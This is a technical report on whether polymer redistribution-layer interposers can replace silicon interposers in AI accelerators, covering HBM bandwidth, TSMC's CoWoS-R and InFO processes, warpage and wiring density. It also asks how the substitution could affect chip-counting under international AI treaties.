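# Organic and Redistribution-Layer Interposers as Substitutes for Silicon Interposers in AI Chips

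## What an interposer does and why treaty monitors might watch it

An interposer is a thin layer of wiring that lies under the chips in a package and carries signals between them. In an AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs large AI models, it mainly connects the processor to its memory. The usual interposer is a slab of silicon, but some designs use only small pieces of silicon, embedded where two chips meet. Others use copper traces in layers of polymer instead of a silicon slab. The difference matters to chip designers because polymer wiring is coarser. It also matters for international agreements on AI, because some of their drafters hope to count AI chips at packaging plants.

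### Why the memory sits beside the processor

A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor must read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply a standard formula in which a chip's maximum speed is the smaller of two quantities: its peak rate of arithmetic, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program performs per byte it reads. When a model is generating text, the second quantity is smaller on essentially all current accelerators.

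A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes. Eight of the newest memory stacks deliver about 16.4 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes roughly 8.5 milliseconds. That caps the output for a single user at about 117 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic units are. Operators can get more total output from each pass by serving many users at once, but the processor must also read a separate cache of intermediate results for each user's conversation.

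The gap between processors' arithmetic speed and their memory bandwidth has grown. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

Accelerator makers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack is a pile of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, on top of a base die, with copper connections running vertically through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the processor and connects to it through a very large number of short wires. Ma and Patterson compare one stack of HBM4, the current generation, with a DDR5 module, the memory stick of an ordinary server, at the same speed per wire. The stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second and the module 51, entirely because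 the stack has 2,048 data wires and the module has 64. The stack also moves about ten times as much data per watt.

### Wires, channels and bandwidth

The data rate per pin is the number of bits that one data wire carries each second. The bandwidth of a stack follows from it:

bandwidth in bytes per second = number of data wires × data rate per pin ÷ 8

For HBM4 at its standard rate of 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s), this gives 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 terabytes per second.

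In principle, a designer could get the same bandwidth from fewer, faster wires. The industry chose a wide interface for "high-speed, low power operation", in the words of *High Bandwidth Memory DRAM (HBM3)* (2023), the previous generation's standard from JEDEC, the trade body that writes memory standards. Manufacturing also favored many slower wires. Before HBM4, memory makers typically built the base die on a DRAM process, which suits storage better than fast logic, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

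A memory stack can use a narrower interface, but this has drawbacks. Yogananda and Li (2026), in *Beyond Host-Side Control*, simulated an HBM4 stack with half the usual data wires, each running at 32 Gb/s. The narrow link freed 61% of the processor edge that a stack normally occupies, but it added at least 20 nanoseconds to a memory access. Assuming the energy efficiency of an existing link, it also used 1.2 picojoules per useful bit, compared with 0.9 for the wide interface. A more efficient link would reverse the energy result. For now, standard HBM4 uses the wide interface, so its packaging has to supply the wires.

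JEDEC groups those wires into channels, which the processor can address independently, so one stack can work on many requests at once. A channel has 64 data wires in both HBM3 and HBM4. HBM4 has twice as many data wires because JEDEC doubled the number of channels from 16 to 32. HBM3E, the faster revision of HBM3 in many current accelerators, kept the 16 channels (Siemens, *HBM3e and HBM4*, 2026). The rates and bandwidths below are the maxima that Ma and Patterson list.

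| | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 16 of 64 bits | 16 of 64 bits | 32 of 64 bits |
| Data wires | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Data rate per pin | 6.4 Gb/s | 9.8 Gb/s | 8 Gb/s |
| Bandwidth per stack | 819 GB/s | 1,254 GB/s | 2,048 GB/s |

From here on, "channel" always means the 64-bit unit. Some documents list 32 channels for HBM3 because each channel splits into two half-width "pseudo-channels". Packaging engineers elsewhere also use "channel" for the path of a single wire.

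By these figures, HBM4 runs each wire more slowly than the fastest HBM3E, and its entire bandwidth gain comes from having twice as many wires. Memory makers have since raised the speed as well. Yogananda and Li cite a recent HBM4 stack that reaches 13 Gb/s per pin, which works out to 3.3 terabytes per second for the stack.

Coarser wiring can reduce either factor in the formula. If a package had room for only 16 of the 32 channels, an HBM4 stack's bandwidth at the standard rate would fall to 1,024 gigabytes per second. If all the wires fitted but the thin copper traces could not carry signals faster than 6.4 Gb/s cleanly past their neighbours, bandwidth would fall to 1,638 gigabytes per second.

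### Why the package substrate is too coarse

Every accelerator sits on a package substrate, a laminated board of copper, resin and glass fibre that connects the package to the circuit board. The substrate already carries power and signals to the chips. Running the memory wires through it as well would be cheaper, but its features are too large.

Engineers describe how fine wiring is by its line/space, which gives the width of a trace and the width of the gap beside it. A line/space of 2/2 µm means traces 2 micrometres wide with gaps of 2 micrometres, so the pitch, the distance from the start of one trace to the start of the next, is 4 micrometres. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), a survey by engineers from Intel, Applied Materials and other suppliers, puts current organic substrates at 9/12 µm, a pitch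 of 21 micrometres. The bumps that join a chip to such a substrate are roughly 100 micrometres apart.

This falls short, as a count of the bumps and traces shows. Yogananda and Li take the HBM4 interface on the processor to be 8 millimetres long and 2.5 millimetres deep, an area of 20 square millimetres. A square grid of bumps 100 micrometres apart puts 2,000 bumps in that area. The data wires alone need 2,048, and the interface also needs connections for commands, clocks, power and ground. The traces are also a problem, because only about 380 fit side by side along 8 millimetres of edge at a 21-micrometre pitch. The data wires would therefore fill six layers of the board before the designer added any grounded traces to shield signals from one another.

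The memory stack also cannot be mounted directly on the board. Its base die connects through microbumps, which are much smaller and closer together than the bumps on a substrate. Chip Scale Review (2022) gives a microbump pitch of 35 micrometres for chips on a silicon interposer, against about 130 micrometres for the bumps between that interposer and the board. At a 35-micrometre pitch, the same 20 square millimetres hold about 16,000 connections. JEDEC has published SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 for ordinary substrates, but had to cut the data signals from 2,048 to 512 and run each one four times as fast to make it fit.

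### Silicon interposers and RDL interposers

An interposer bridges this gap in scale. Microbumps attach the processor and memory stacks to its upper face, dense wires inside it connect them to each other, and larger bumps on its lower face connect it to the package substrate.

A silicon interposer is a piece of silicon wafer with copper wiring on top and vertical copper connections through it. The wiring is made with the same kind of process that chip factories use to wire transistors, so its traces can be less than a micrometre wide. Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, introduced silicon interposers in 2011 to join several small dies into one large device, and AMD later used them to attach HBM to graphics processors.

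An RDL interposer consists of redistribution layers, which are copper traces in polymer, without a silicon slab. Because the polymer is organic, many engineers call it an organic interposer. It can therefore be confused with the package substrate, which is also organic but has wiring several times coarser. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has produced its version, CoWoS-R, in volume since 2023, and its *CoWoS* page gives a minimum pitch of 4 micrometres. The figures below compare all three kinds of wiring. The bump pitch for silicon comes from Chip Scale Review, and the rest come from van Eisden and colleagues.

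| | Line/space | Pitch of the bumps under the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Package substrate | 9/12 µm | about 100 µm |
| RDL interposer | 2/2 µm | 40–50 µm |
| Silicon interposer | below 1/1 µm | about 35 µm |

The RDL interposer comes close to silicon in bump pitch, but its line/space is at least twice as coarse. Each layer therefore holds at most half as many wires, and a designer who wants the full HBM interface has to add layers or give something up.

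Designers accept this because silicon also has drawbacks. Van Eisden and colleagues note that wafer processing is expensive and that few large interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC makes silicon interposers only up to about 2,700 square millimetres and recommends its other two types, CoWoS-R and a hybrid with embedded silicon pieces, for anything larger. Accelerators keep growing as their makers add memory stacks, so a firm may well choose polymer without intending to avoid silicon or the people who monitor it.

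### Packaging as a place to count chips

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI development, and most depend on controlling the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include tracking chip production, because chips are easier to count where they are made than to find afterwards. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, but they may miss smaller ones. If monitors register every new chip at the factory, no new chips reach a hidden site. This requires a chokepoint, a production step that so few firms or machines can perform that watching them reveals most of the output. Packaging looks like one because memory makers produce HBM separately and it meets the processor only in the package (AI Frontiers,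 *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026), so a count of finished packages is close to a count of working accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC dominates the CoWoS packaging that frontier accelerators use, and that no alternative matches its scale or yield.

That last point is true of the current market, but it would be less true if other firms could join HBM to a processor with copper and polymer, using equipment already common in the packaging industry. Monitors could then no longer track nearly all new AI chips by watching TSMC's packaging lines, though they could still watch the other concentrated steps that Koopmanschap and Barten list, including the production of HBM, which only three firms make in quantity.

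Whether they can depends partly on how much bandwidth an accelerator loses without the silicon, which is determined by how many memory channels an RDL interposer can carry and at what data rate per pin. If the loss is large, anyone who packaged chips secretly would have much weaker hardware. It also depends on whether monitors could count the tools used to make these interposers, chiefly the lithography machines that print the wiring pattern and the plating equipment that deposits the copper, or whether too many factories already own them for other work.

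## How TSMC builds InFO and CoWoS-R without a silicon slab

TSMC makes two families of package that can join chips with copper wiring in polymer. InFO, short for Integrated Fan-Out, is most common in phone and laptop processors, and a larger version joins several chips for network equipment. CoWoS-R belongs to the CoWoS family (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which TSMC sells mainly for processors with HBM. The wiring in InFO and CoWoS-R is much the same, and the main difference is that TSMC places the chips before making the wiring for InFO and after making it for CoWoS-R.

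### Making the layers

*Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (Scott, Bae and colleagues, 2020), by engineers at the packaging contractor Amkor, describes the process in detail. Amkor, like TSMC with CoWoS-R, completes the wiring before attaching any chips.

Production starts on a carrier, a flat disc of glass or silicon that supports the wiring, which is only 20 to 40 micrometres thick and could not stay flat by itself. Glass is transparent, so a laser can later shine through it and break down a thin separation layer that holds the wiring to the carrier. Suppliers also sell glass with thermal expansion rates from 2 to 12 parts per million per degree Celsius. Silicon carriers are cheaper unless the packager reuses the glass, and they expand at the same rate as the chips. *Advanced Packaging Part 2* (Patel, 2022) reports that TSMC appeared to prefer silicon and its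 rival ASE appeared to prefer glass.

The packager then builds each layer in the same way:

1. A coating machine spins liquid polymer, often a polyimide, into an even film.
2. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto the film. The polymer is sensitive to light, so a developer can wash out small holes for the vias, the vertical connections between layers. An oven then cures the polymer.
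3. A sputtering machine covers the surface with a very thin seed layer of metal, which conducts electricity and helps the copper stick.
4. The coating machine adds photoresist, a temporary light-sensitive film.
5. A further exposure prints the pattern of the traces in the resist, and developer opens slots down to the seed layer.
6. The wafer goes into a plating bath. Current flows through the seed layer, and copper grows in the open slots and vias.
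7. A solvent strips off the resist.
8. A short chemical etch removes the seed layer between the traces, which would otherwise short them all together.

Engineers call this the semi-additive process. The last step works because the seed layer is much thinner than the traces, so an etch long enough to clear the seed takes little copper off them. *Wet Surface Treatment for Preventing Pattern Collapse of Dry-Film Photoresist* describes a small interposer with a seed of 40 nanometres of titanium under 80 nanometres of copper, and its finest traces were 2 micrometres thick.

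Printing the resist is harder. *Development and Optimization of Fine-Pitch RDL for RDL Interposer* (2026) reports traces at 2/2 µm made with resist about 5 µm thick, so each wall of resist was two and a half times as tall as it was wide. Underexposed walls deformed or collapsed. The exposure light had wavelengths of 300 to 500 nanometres. A 2 µm line is at least four times as wide as that, so the packager does not need the short-wavelength machines that print transistors.

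For the next layer, the packager coats the wafer with polymer again and repeats the sequence. CoWoS-R had up to six layers in 2022, according to the industry website SemiWiki. Chip Scale Review (2024) describes a research interposer that also had six layers, at 2/2 µm, and joined 12 small chips. A defect in any layer can ruin the whole piece. The process in *M-Series Fan-out Interposer Technology (MFIT) with vertical interconnect blocks* (Davis and San Jose, 2025) therefore includes an electrical test and a full optical inspection in each pass.

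On the last layer, the packager plates metal pads that solder can wet. A bonding machine sets the processor and memory stacks face down on these pads, and an oven melts the microbumps to join the chips to the pads. Glass and silicon expand by different amounts in the oven, so the designer may have to draw the pads slightly closer together or further apart than the bumps. Resin then fills the gaps around the bumps, epoxy moulding compound encases the chips, and a grinder exposes their backs so that heat can escape. The packager removes the carrier only after these steps, then adds larger solder bumps to the exposed underside, saws the wafer into modules and solders each module to a package substrate.

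### What the silicon route needs

A silicon interposer is thicker, at roughly 100 micrometres, and Scott and colleagues describe it as having two to four layers of copper on its upper side. Unlike polymer wiring, it requires the manufacturer to create a path for current through the slab and then thin the slab.

A plasma etcher first cuts deep, narrow holes into the wafer for the copper that will carry the current. *Fabrication and Electrical Characterization of High Aspect Ratio Through-Silicon Vias* describes how the maker then lines the holes with an insulator, adds a barrier and a seed layer, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. The holes still end inside the wafer, so the maker has to fix the wafer to a support and grind and polish its back until the copper shows.

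Manufacturers usually make the horizontal wiring with damascene, the method used in chip factories. They deposit a layer of silicon oxide, etch trenches into it, cover everything with copper and polish the surface until copper remains only in the trenches. The semi-additive process grows the copper first and then puts the insulator around it.

Thin silicon interposers were hard to make at first. In *Behind CoWoS (part 1)* (Ho, 2026), Shin-Puu Jeng, a former TSMC packaging executive, recalls a crisis in which yield dropped as low as zero. TSMC and Xilinx had to solve it together before CoWoS succeeded.

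| Task | Silicon interposer | RDL interposer |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Silicon wafer that stays in the package | Polymer and copper on a carrier that comes off |
| Insulator between wires | Silicon oxide, deposited from vapour | Polymer, coated as a liquid |
| Wires | Etch trenches, fill with copper, polish | Plate copper into resist slots, strip resist, etch seed |
| Connections through the body | Deep-etched holes, lined and filled | Ordinary vias in each polymer layer |
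| Reaching the underside | Grind and polish the silicon | Release the carrier |
| Attaching chips | Microbumps, resin, moulding | Microbumps, resin, moulding |

A plant that makes only RDL interposers can therefore do without deep silicon etchers, oxide deposition chambers and machines for thinning and polishing the silicon slab. It still needs coating, lithography, sputtering, plating and wet-etching equipment, and a grinder for the moulded chips. It also needs the same fine-pitch bonding machines as a plant that uses silicon, because HBM comes with microbumps whichever interposer it sits on.

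Finer lines may also make polishing necessary again. Yu, Yen and colleagues, in a 2018 paper summarised on TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* page, made traces 2 micrometres wide with gaps of 1 micrometre by cutting trenches in a polymer film, filling them with copper and polishing the surface, as a chip factory would. The shorter list of tools therefore applies to the semi-additive process at around 2/2 µm, and a packager who tried to match silicon more closely might have to buy some of the machines it leaves out.

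### Chips first and chips last

To make an InFO package, TSMC first sets finished dies on a carrier and moulds epoxy around them to form an artificial wafer. It then builds the redistribution layers on top. The copper in these layers connects directly to the dies' pads, without microbumps. The epoxy adds area around each die, so the wiring can fan out to solder bumps that would not fit under the die.

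InFO_oS, "on substrate", uses this method for larger products. TSMC joins several dies with InFO wiring and mounts the result on a package substrate. Yu (2021), in *TSMC Packaging Technologies for Chiplets and 3D*, dates mass production of the first version to 2018 and reports a solder bump pitch of 130 micrometres. A 2021 paper by Chiang, Tai and colleagues, on TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* page, describes a later and much larger test version that joined two logic dies and eight input/output dies through five layers at 2/2 µm, over 2,100 square millimetres. Because InFO_oS starts from the same kind of wafer as ordinary InFO, TSMC could make it with existing InFO tools, materials and production capacity. According to Patel, the most common products made with that capacity are Apple's iPhone and Mac processors, so production lines for consumer chips can also make multi-chip wiring this fine.

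If the chips go in first, a fault in the wiring destroys them. If each layer has probability *y* of being made correctly, a stack of *n* layers has probability *y*ⁿ. With six layers and an assumed 98% success rate for each, that is about 89%, so a chips-first packager would lose about one set of chips in nine. A chips-last packager can test the interposers first and leave the faulty ones empty, which wastes only some polymer, copper and machine time.

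The loss may be tolerable for a phone chip with a few layers of wiring. An AI accelerator carries one or more very large processor dies and several HBM stacks, sometimes eight or more, and losing all of them to a broken trace would be expensive. Davis and San Jose say they avoid chips-first wiring in AI packages because it commits costly processors too early. Chips-last assembly also avoids exposing the memory to the repeated heating of the polymer, typically to between 200 and 250 °C. Chips can still be lost if the bonding fails, and Davis and San Jose test each module right after bonding, before the resin goes in.

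CoWoS-R, which TSMC has made in volume since 2023 at a 4-micrometre pitch, is chips-last, as are all the CoWoS types.

### Putting some silicon back

CoWoS-L, TSMC's hybrid type, has polymer wiring across the whole interposer and small silicon bridges, which TSMC calls local silicon interconnects, where two chips need dense connections. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes how TSMC builds it. TSMC plates copper posts on a carrier, places tested bridges among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound and polishes the surface flat. It then adds a redistribution layer on top, bonds the chips, and adds another layer underneath.

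Making the bridges requires most of the tools used for silicon interposers. The bridges have copper connections through the silicon, and the finer of the two types has damascene wires at 0.8/0.8 µm. A contractor without a chip factory could place and mould the bridges but would have to buy them from a company that has one. CoWoS-L therefore avoids the size limit of silicon interposers but still depends on silicon wiring, while CoWoS-R could avoid both.

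That size limit comes from lithography. Scanners can print about 830 square millimetres at a time, an area called one reticle. TSMC has to print a three-reticle silicon interposer with four masks and stitch the patterns together at the edges. Hu and colleagues expected great difficulty at four reticles or more, because extra masks slow production, errors build up at the joins, each wafer yields fewer interposers, and each interposer has more area where a defect can fall. TSMC recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R above 3.3 reticles.

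TSMC states that CoWoS-L has been in volume production at 3.5 reticles since 2024. TSMC has shown much larger areas with polymer wiring alone. Yu describes a version of InFO that spreads across an entire wafer, but its 5/5 µm lines are too coarse for the usual HBM interface. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3.3-reticle CoWoS-R test package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks, which TSMC built to try out a liquid-cooling design. It removed more than 5 kilowatts of heat. The test shows that TSMC can assemble a CoWoS-R package the size of a current large accelerator, but it did not measure how fast the memory could run.

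### Flexibility and warpage

TSMC chose CoWoS-R for that experiment partly because it tolerates warpage better. Packages warp because their materials expand at different rates. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree and copper by about 17, with the package substrate usually in between. Suppose the substrate shrinks by 10 parts per million per degree more than the silicon above it. When a 50-millimetre module cools by 200 degrees after soldering, its edge would shift 50 micrometres sideways relative to the substrate if nothing held them together. The solder bumps prevent this movement, which bends the parts and strains the bumps, most of all at the corners.

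An RDL interposer is thin and fairly soft, and deforms with the parts on either side of it. TSMC states that this greatly reduces the strain energy in the solder bumps between the interposer and the substrate. The supporting results are good, but they do not always compare RDL interposers with silicon ones. In a 2021 paper on TSMC's *Interconnect* page, Lin, Yew and colleagues put CoWoS-R packages with four layers through up to 2,500 cycles between −40 and 125 °C and found no cracks or separated layers. Their computer model compared these packages with a single large chip soldered directly to a substrate. A silicon interposer also improves on that arrangement, and Yu credits it with protecting the fragile wiring inside the chip.

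Scott and colleagues made the direct comparison, in a simulation of a 68-millimetre package with one processor and six HBM stacks. They changed only the interposer, from 100 micrometres of silicon to 31 micrometres of polymer and copper. Stress fell at every point they checked, including the corner bumps above and below the interposer. The effect on flatness was mixed:

| Simulated warpage | Silicon interposer | RDL interposer |
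|---|---|---|
| Module alone, at soldering temperature | about 70 µm | about 40 µm |
| Module alone, at room temperature | about 20 µm | about 60 µm |
| Whole package with lid | baseline | about 20% more |

The flatter module at soldering temperature is an advantage because every bump has to meet its pad at that point. The whole package was less flat, but still within the 200 micrometres that the engineers considered acceptable. The engineers had kept a substrate and other materials suited to silicon, and expected better results from materials chosen for polymer. The simulation comes from a company that sells the RDL version, and it assumed that all layers stick perfectly and never age. Amkor also built a test package of nearly the same size with four redistribution layers, and every sample passed its reliability tests, including 25 that went through 1,000 temperature cycles.

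Warpage gets harder to control as packages grow. For a sheet that bends evenly, the height of the bow rises with the square of its length. If a 68-millimetre package bows by 100 micrometres, a 110-millimetre package with the same curvature bows by about 260. The chips and fine wiring in the large InFO_oS test package covered only about a sixth of its 110-by-110-millimetre substrate, and a flexible interposer can do little to reduce bowing in the rest. In the simulation by Scott and colleagues, most of the bowing in the RDL version was outside the module, near the corners of the package, where it depends on the substrate and the lid. Packages of this size need stiffer or better-matched substrates and lids, whichever interposer they use.

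The wafer can also warp while the packager is building the layers. Each polymer layer is cured with heat, then shrinks as it cools, at a different rate from the copper inside it. In *Modeling and Simulation for Predicting Thermo-Mechanical Behavior of Wafer-Level Cu-PI RDLs*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this mismatch between copper and polyimide was the main cause of warpage in their wafers. Machines have trouble holding a warped wafer by suction, and parts of it may be out of focus or misaligned when the next layer is patterned. Chu and colleagues suggest adjusting the share of copper in each layer to balance the forces.

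*Fine-Line RDL Structure Analysis of Fan-Out Chip-on-Substrate Platform*, a study of ASE's equivalent technology, notes that HBM requires additional layers, which increase warpage and stress. In its *Novel Low-Warpage Hyper RDL (HRDL) Interposer* project, the 3DIC Lab at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan made the layers separately and then bonded them together. This reduced warpage from 2.8 millimetres with the ordinary process to 0.1 millimetres. The lab has shown this with three layers, and the method requires a precise copper-to-copper bonding step that the ordinary process does not. Until something like it reaches production, a designer who adds layers to make up for coarse lines has to accept more warpage and a lower yield.

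### Capacitors and the 2022 limit on HBM3

Removing the slab also removes a convenient place for capacitors. When thousands of memory wires switch together, the chips suddenly draw more current. The path from the power supply has some inductance, which resists quick changes, so the voltage at the chip dips:

voltage dip = inductance × change in current ÷ time taken

For example, a rise of 5 amperes in one nanosecond through 10 picohenries lowers a supply of about one volt by 50 millivolts. Such dips shift when each signal switches. At 6.4 Gb/s a bit lasts 156 picoseconds, half as long as at 3.2 Gb/s, so a small shift can make the receiver read the wrong value. A capacitor close to the chip reduces the dip by supplying charge until current arrives from further away.

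TSMC can etch deep-trench capacitors into a silicon interposer. Hu and colleagues cite earlier TSMC results in which the first generation of these capacitors cut the initial voltage dip by 72%. Polymer offers no place for them, so an RDL interposer needs integrated passive devices (IPDs), which are small, separate pieces of silicon made up mostly of capacitors. The packager mounts them in or under the interposer, as near to the processor as possible, so the package may still contain a good deal of silicon.

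TSMC presented CoWoS-R+, a version built around such parts, in *Organic Interposer CoWoS-R+ (plus) Technology* (2022). It added many high-density IPDs and thick copper for power. It also included a fine-pitch silicon block for connections, so it partly resembles CoWoS-L.

TSMC showed CoWoS-R+ at ECTC 2022. Patel (2022) wrote in *Packaging Developments From ECTC 2022* that customers could run HBM3 at its full 6.4 Gb/s on CoWoS-R+ but not on plain CoWoS-R. According to Patel, HBM3 was harder to support than earlier memory because its data rate was double the 3.2 Gb/s of HBM2E and because wider stacks had lengthened the wires to about 5.5 millimetres. Both changes leave less margin for noise on the power supply, and Patel credited the dense IPDs with restoring that margin. Since CoWoS-R+ also had the silicon block, the comparison does not isolate what the IPDs contributed.

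The limit applied to TSMC's technology in June 2022, when no CoWoS-R product had shipped and TSMC was certifying HBM3 on silicon interposers. Amazon has since paired organic interposers with fast HBM in its Trainium2 and Trainium3 accelerators.

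## How many memory wires fit at a 4-micrometre pitch

A polymer interposer fits at most half as many wires in each layer as silicon's finest wiring. The memory standard fixes the number of channels in every stack. A designer who runs out of room for them can add layers, which raises expense somewhat and lowers yield, or run the crowded wires more slowly. Leaving channels unconnected is usually worse, because the processor cannot reach the memory behind them.

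The disadvantage of a coarse pitch therefore depends on how many layers the full interface needs. At 4 micrometres, HBM4 needs two to five layers of signal wiring, depending mainly on how many grounded traces the designer puts between the signals.

### Counting tracks and layers

A track is a position where one trace can run. The number of signal wires that fit in a layer follows from the pitch:

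signal wires per millimetre per layer = (1,000 ÷ pitch in µm) × share of tracks that carry signals

At a 4-micrometre pitch there are 250 tracks per millimetre. If every track carries a signal, the layer holds 250 signal wires per millimetre. If the designer puts a grounded trace beside each signal, so that signals and grounds alternate, it holds 125. The number of signal layers is then:

signal layers = total signals ÷ (signal wires per millimetre per layer × width of the edge in mm), rounded up

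The total number of wires and the width both have to be assumed. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires, plus wires for commands, addresses and clocks. Shih, Lin and colleagues at SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging contractor, count 1,700 connections in all in *Electrical design challenges of multi-layered fan-out RDL MCM packaging* (2023). HBM4 has twice as many channels, so the calculation below uses an assumed total of 3,400 signals.

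Shih and colleagues spread the wires over a width of 6 millimetres, while Yogananda and Li assumed the HBM4 interface was 8 millimetres long. HBM4 occupies the same length of processor edge as HBM3, according to Design & Reuse's *Pre-verified Interface IP Subsystems reduce design risk and accelerate time-to-market*, so the table applies both widths to both generations. The table also assumes straight wires and no space lost to the pads under the chips.

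| Signal layers needed at a 4 µm pitch | No ground traces | A ground trace beside each signal |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 6 mm edge | 2 | 3 |
| HBM3, 8 mm edge | 1 | 2 |
| HBM4, 6 mm edge | 3 | 5 |
| HBM4, 8 mm edge | 2 | 4 |

One compromise between the two columns is to use one ground trace for every two signals. Two-thirds of the tracks then carry signals, and HBM4 fits in three signal layers on the wider edge.

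The interposer also needs layers for ground and power. The simpler of SPIL's two HBM designs has no ground traces among the signals. It has two signal layers with a ground layer between them, and a fourth layer for power. The shielded design has two signal layers, two ground layers and one power layer. SPIL counts 750 wires across 6 millimetres in a shielded layer, which matches the formula exactly. Two such layers hold 1,500 wires, 200 too few, and Shih and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that the signals may need up to three layers.

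An interposer with four signal layers for HBM4 would need nine layers in total if it followed SPIL's shielded design. Marvell's HBM4-class link also has nine organic layers, while CoWoS-R had at most six in 2022. At the 98% success rate per layer assumed earlier, about 92% of four-layer interposers would be good, but only 83% of nine-layer ones.

### A silicon interposer with a 4.1-micrometre pitch

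The comparison with silicon changes when we consider the lines designers actually draw. *Occamy* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a research processor of the same name from ETH Zurich. It has two processor chips, each with a 16-gigabyte stack of HBM2E, the generation before HBM3. All four parts sit on a silicon interposer that GlobalFoundries made with a 65-nanometre process.

The wires between each processor and its memory are 2.5 micrometres wide at a pitch of 4.1 micrometres, which leaves gaps of 1.6 micrometres. The interposer has four metal layers, with memory wires on the odd layers and ground shields on the even ones. No memory wire is longer than 4.9 millimetres.

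By the formula, that is 244 wires per millimetre per layer, slightly fewer than TSMC's polymer wiring can hold at its minimum pitch. Occamy still connects the whole memory interface. Its designers specified the full HBM2E rate of 3.2 Gb/s per pin, or about 410 gigabytes per second for each stack. Two signal layers at this density could carry 1,700 signals through a strip 3.5 millimetres wide. The team reached a routing density of nearly 100% in the areas between the chips.

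ETH Zurich had the Occamy chips made and ran a complete language model on them. Their memory interface is fairly undemanding, though, because HBM3 wires run at twice the rate of Occamy's and HBM4 has twice as many wires. Occamy shows that a silicon interposer can carry a full HBM interface without lines finer than those of CoWoS-R, but it does not show how well such lines work at 6.4 or 8 Gb/s.

The wires between Occamy's two processors are even coarser, at 3.2 micrometres wide with a pitch of 6.4 micrometres, and are 8.8 millimetres long. The memory wires run on alternate metal layers, which is common practice. Synopsys' *Stop Finding HBM Signal Integrity Problems After Routing*, a demonstration of chip-design software, also puts the HBM signals of a silicon interposer on two metal layers and adds shielding alongside them.

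### Why designers forgo the finest lines

A thin trace has a high resistance:

resistance = resistivity × length ÷ (width × thickness)

Copper's resistivity is about 0.017 ohm-micrometres. A trace 5 millimetres long, 2 micrometres wide and 2 micrometres thick therefore has a resistance of about 21 ohms. If the trace is 1 micrometre wide and 1 micrometre thick, the resistance is 85 ohms, and narrowing it to 0.5 micrometres at the same thickness doubles that to 170 ohms. The transmitter has to charge the trace and the input of the receiving chip through this resistance. If the resistance is too high, the voltage does not settle before the next bit starts, and successive bits interfere with each other.

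The fine wiring on silicon is usually thin as well as narrow. In *Key Technologies and Design Aspects for Wafer Level Packaging*, Zoschke, Oppermann and colleagues put the limit on metal thickness at about 1 micrometre, with about 2 micrometres of insulator between layers. In 2024 they reported simulations of polymer wiring with copper 2 micrometres thick and polymer 6 micrometres thick. At line/spaces of 4/4 and 3/3 µm, the signal lost about 0.2 decibels per millimetre at frequencies up to 5 gigahertz. The loss was considerably higher for 1/1 µm wiring in silicon oxide with copper 1 micrometre thick.

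A polymer link 5 millimetres long would lose about 1 decibel in the Fraunhofer simulation, which leaves about 89% of the voltage. Loss also rises with the data rate, because high-frequency current concentrates near the surface of the copper.

Resistance matters more as wires get longer. *CLIPGen* (2026) models the energy of links between chips, comparing fine wires on a silicon interposer with coarse wires on an ordinary package substrate. For a 16-nanometre TSMC process, the transmitter energy for the silicon wires rose from 0.8 femtojoules per bit at 2 millimetres to 28 at 9.5 millimetres. The substrate was more efficient beyond about 10 millimetres, and at 25 millimetres it used half as much energy as the silicon wires.

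HBM links are shorter than that, so silicon would still have the advantage in this model. But most of its advantage at short distances comes from its smaller bumps, which store less charge. An RDL interposer also connects to the chips through microbumps, so it should avoid much of the penalty the model assigns to the substrate.

Wider traces have lower resistance, but at a fixed pitch they leave narrower gaps, which increases crosstalk. When the voltage on one trace changes, electric and magnetic fields induce a small pulse on its neighbours. The pulse is larger when the traces run side by side for longer distances. A grounded trace between two signal traces, or a ground layer directly above or below them, absorbs much of the field. But ground traces take up tracks that could carry signals, and wide signal traces leave less room for them.

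Zoschke and colleagues found no significant difference in crosstalk between polymer and silicon-type wiring when the signal and ground lines were arranged similarly. Finer lines leave room for more shielding, but in their simulations the added signal loss outweighed the benefit. They recommend accepting some crosstalk and choosing dimensions that keep the loss low.

Crosstalk is worse at very high density. *A 0.65-pJ/bit 3.6-TB/s/mm I/O Interface with XTalk Minimizing Affine Signaling* (2024) proposes a link for a future generation of HBM with closely packed wires. At 5 gigahertz, the signal loses about 10 decibels along the wire, leaving 32% of its original voltage. Crosstalk at the far end is about 6% of the original voltage, or 24 decibels below it, and nearly all of it comes from the four nearest wires. The interface encodes data across a group of wires so that the receiver can cancel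 the crosstalk. This could save the space used by shields, but the memory stack would need matching circuits, which a packager cannot add.

For links of about 5 millimetres, silicon's advantage over 2/2 µm polymer is smaller than the minimum line widths suggest. Silicon keeps some advantage because designers can use wide traces for signals and the finest lines for the shields between them, where resistance matters less.

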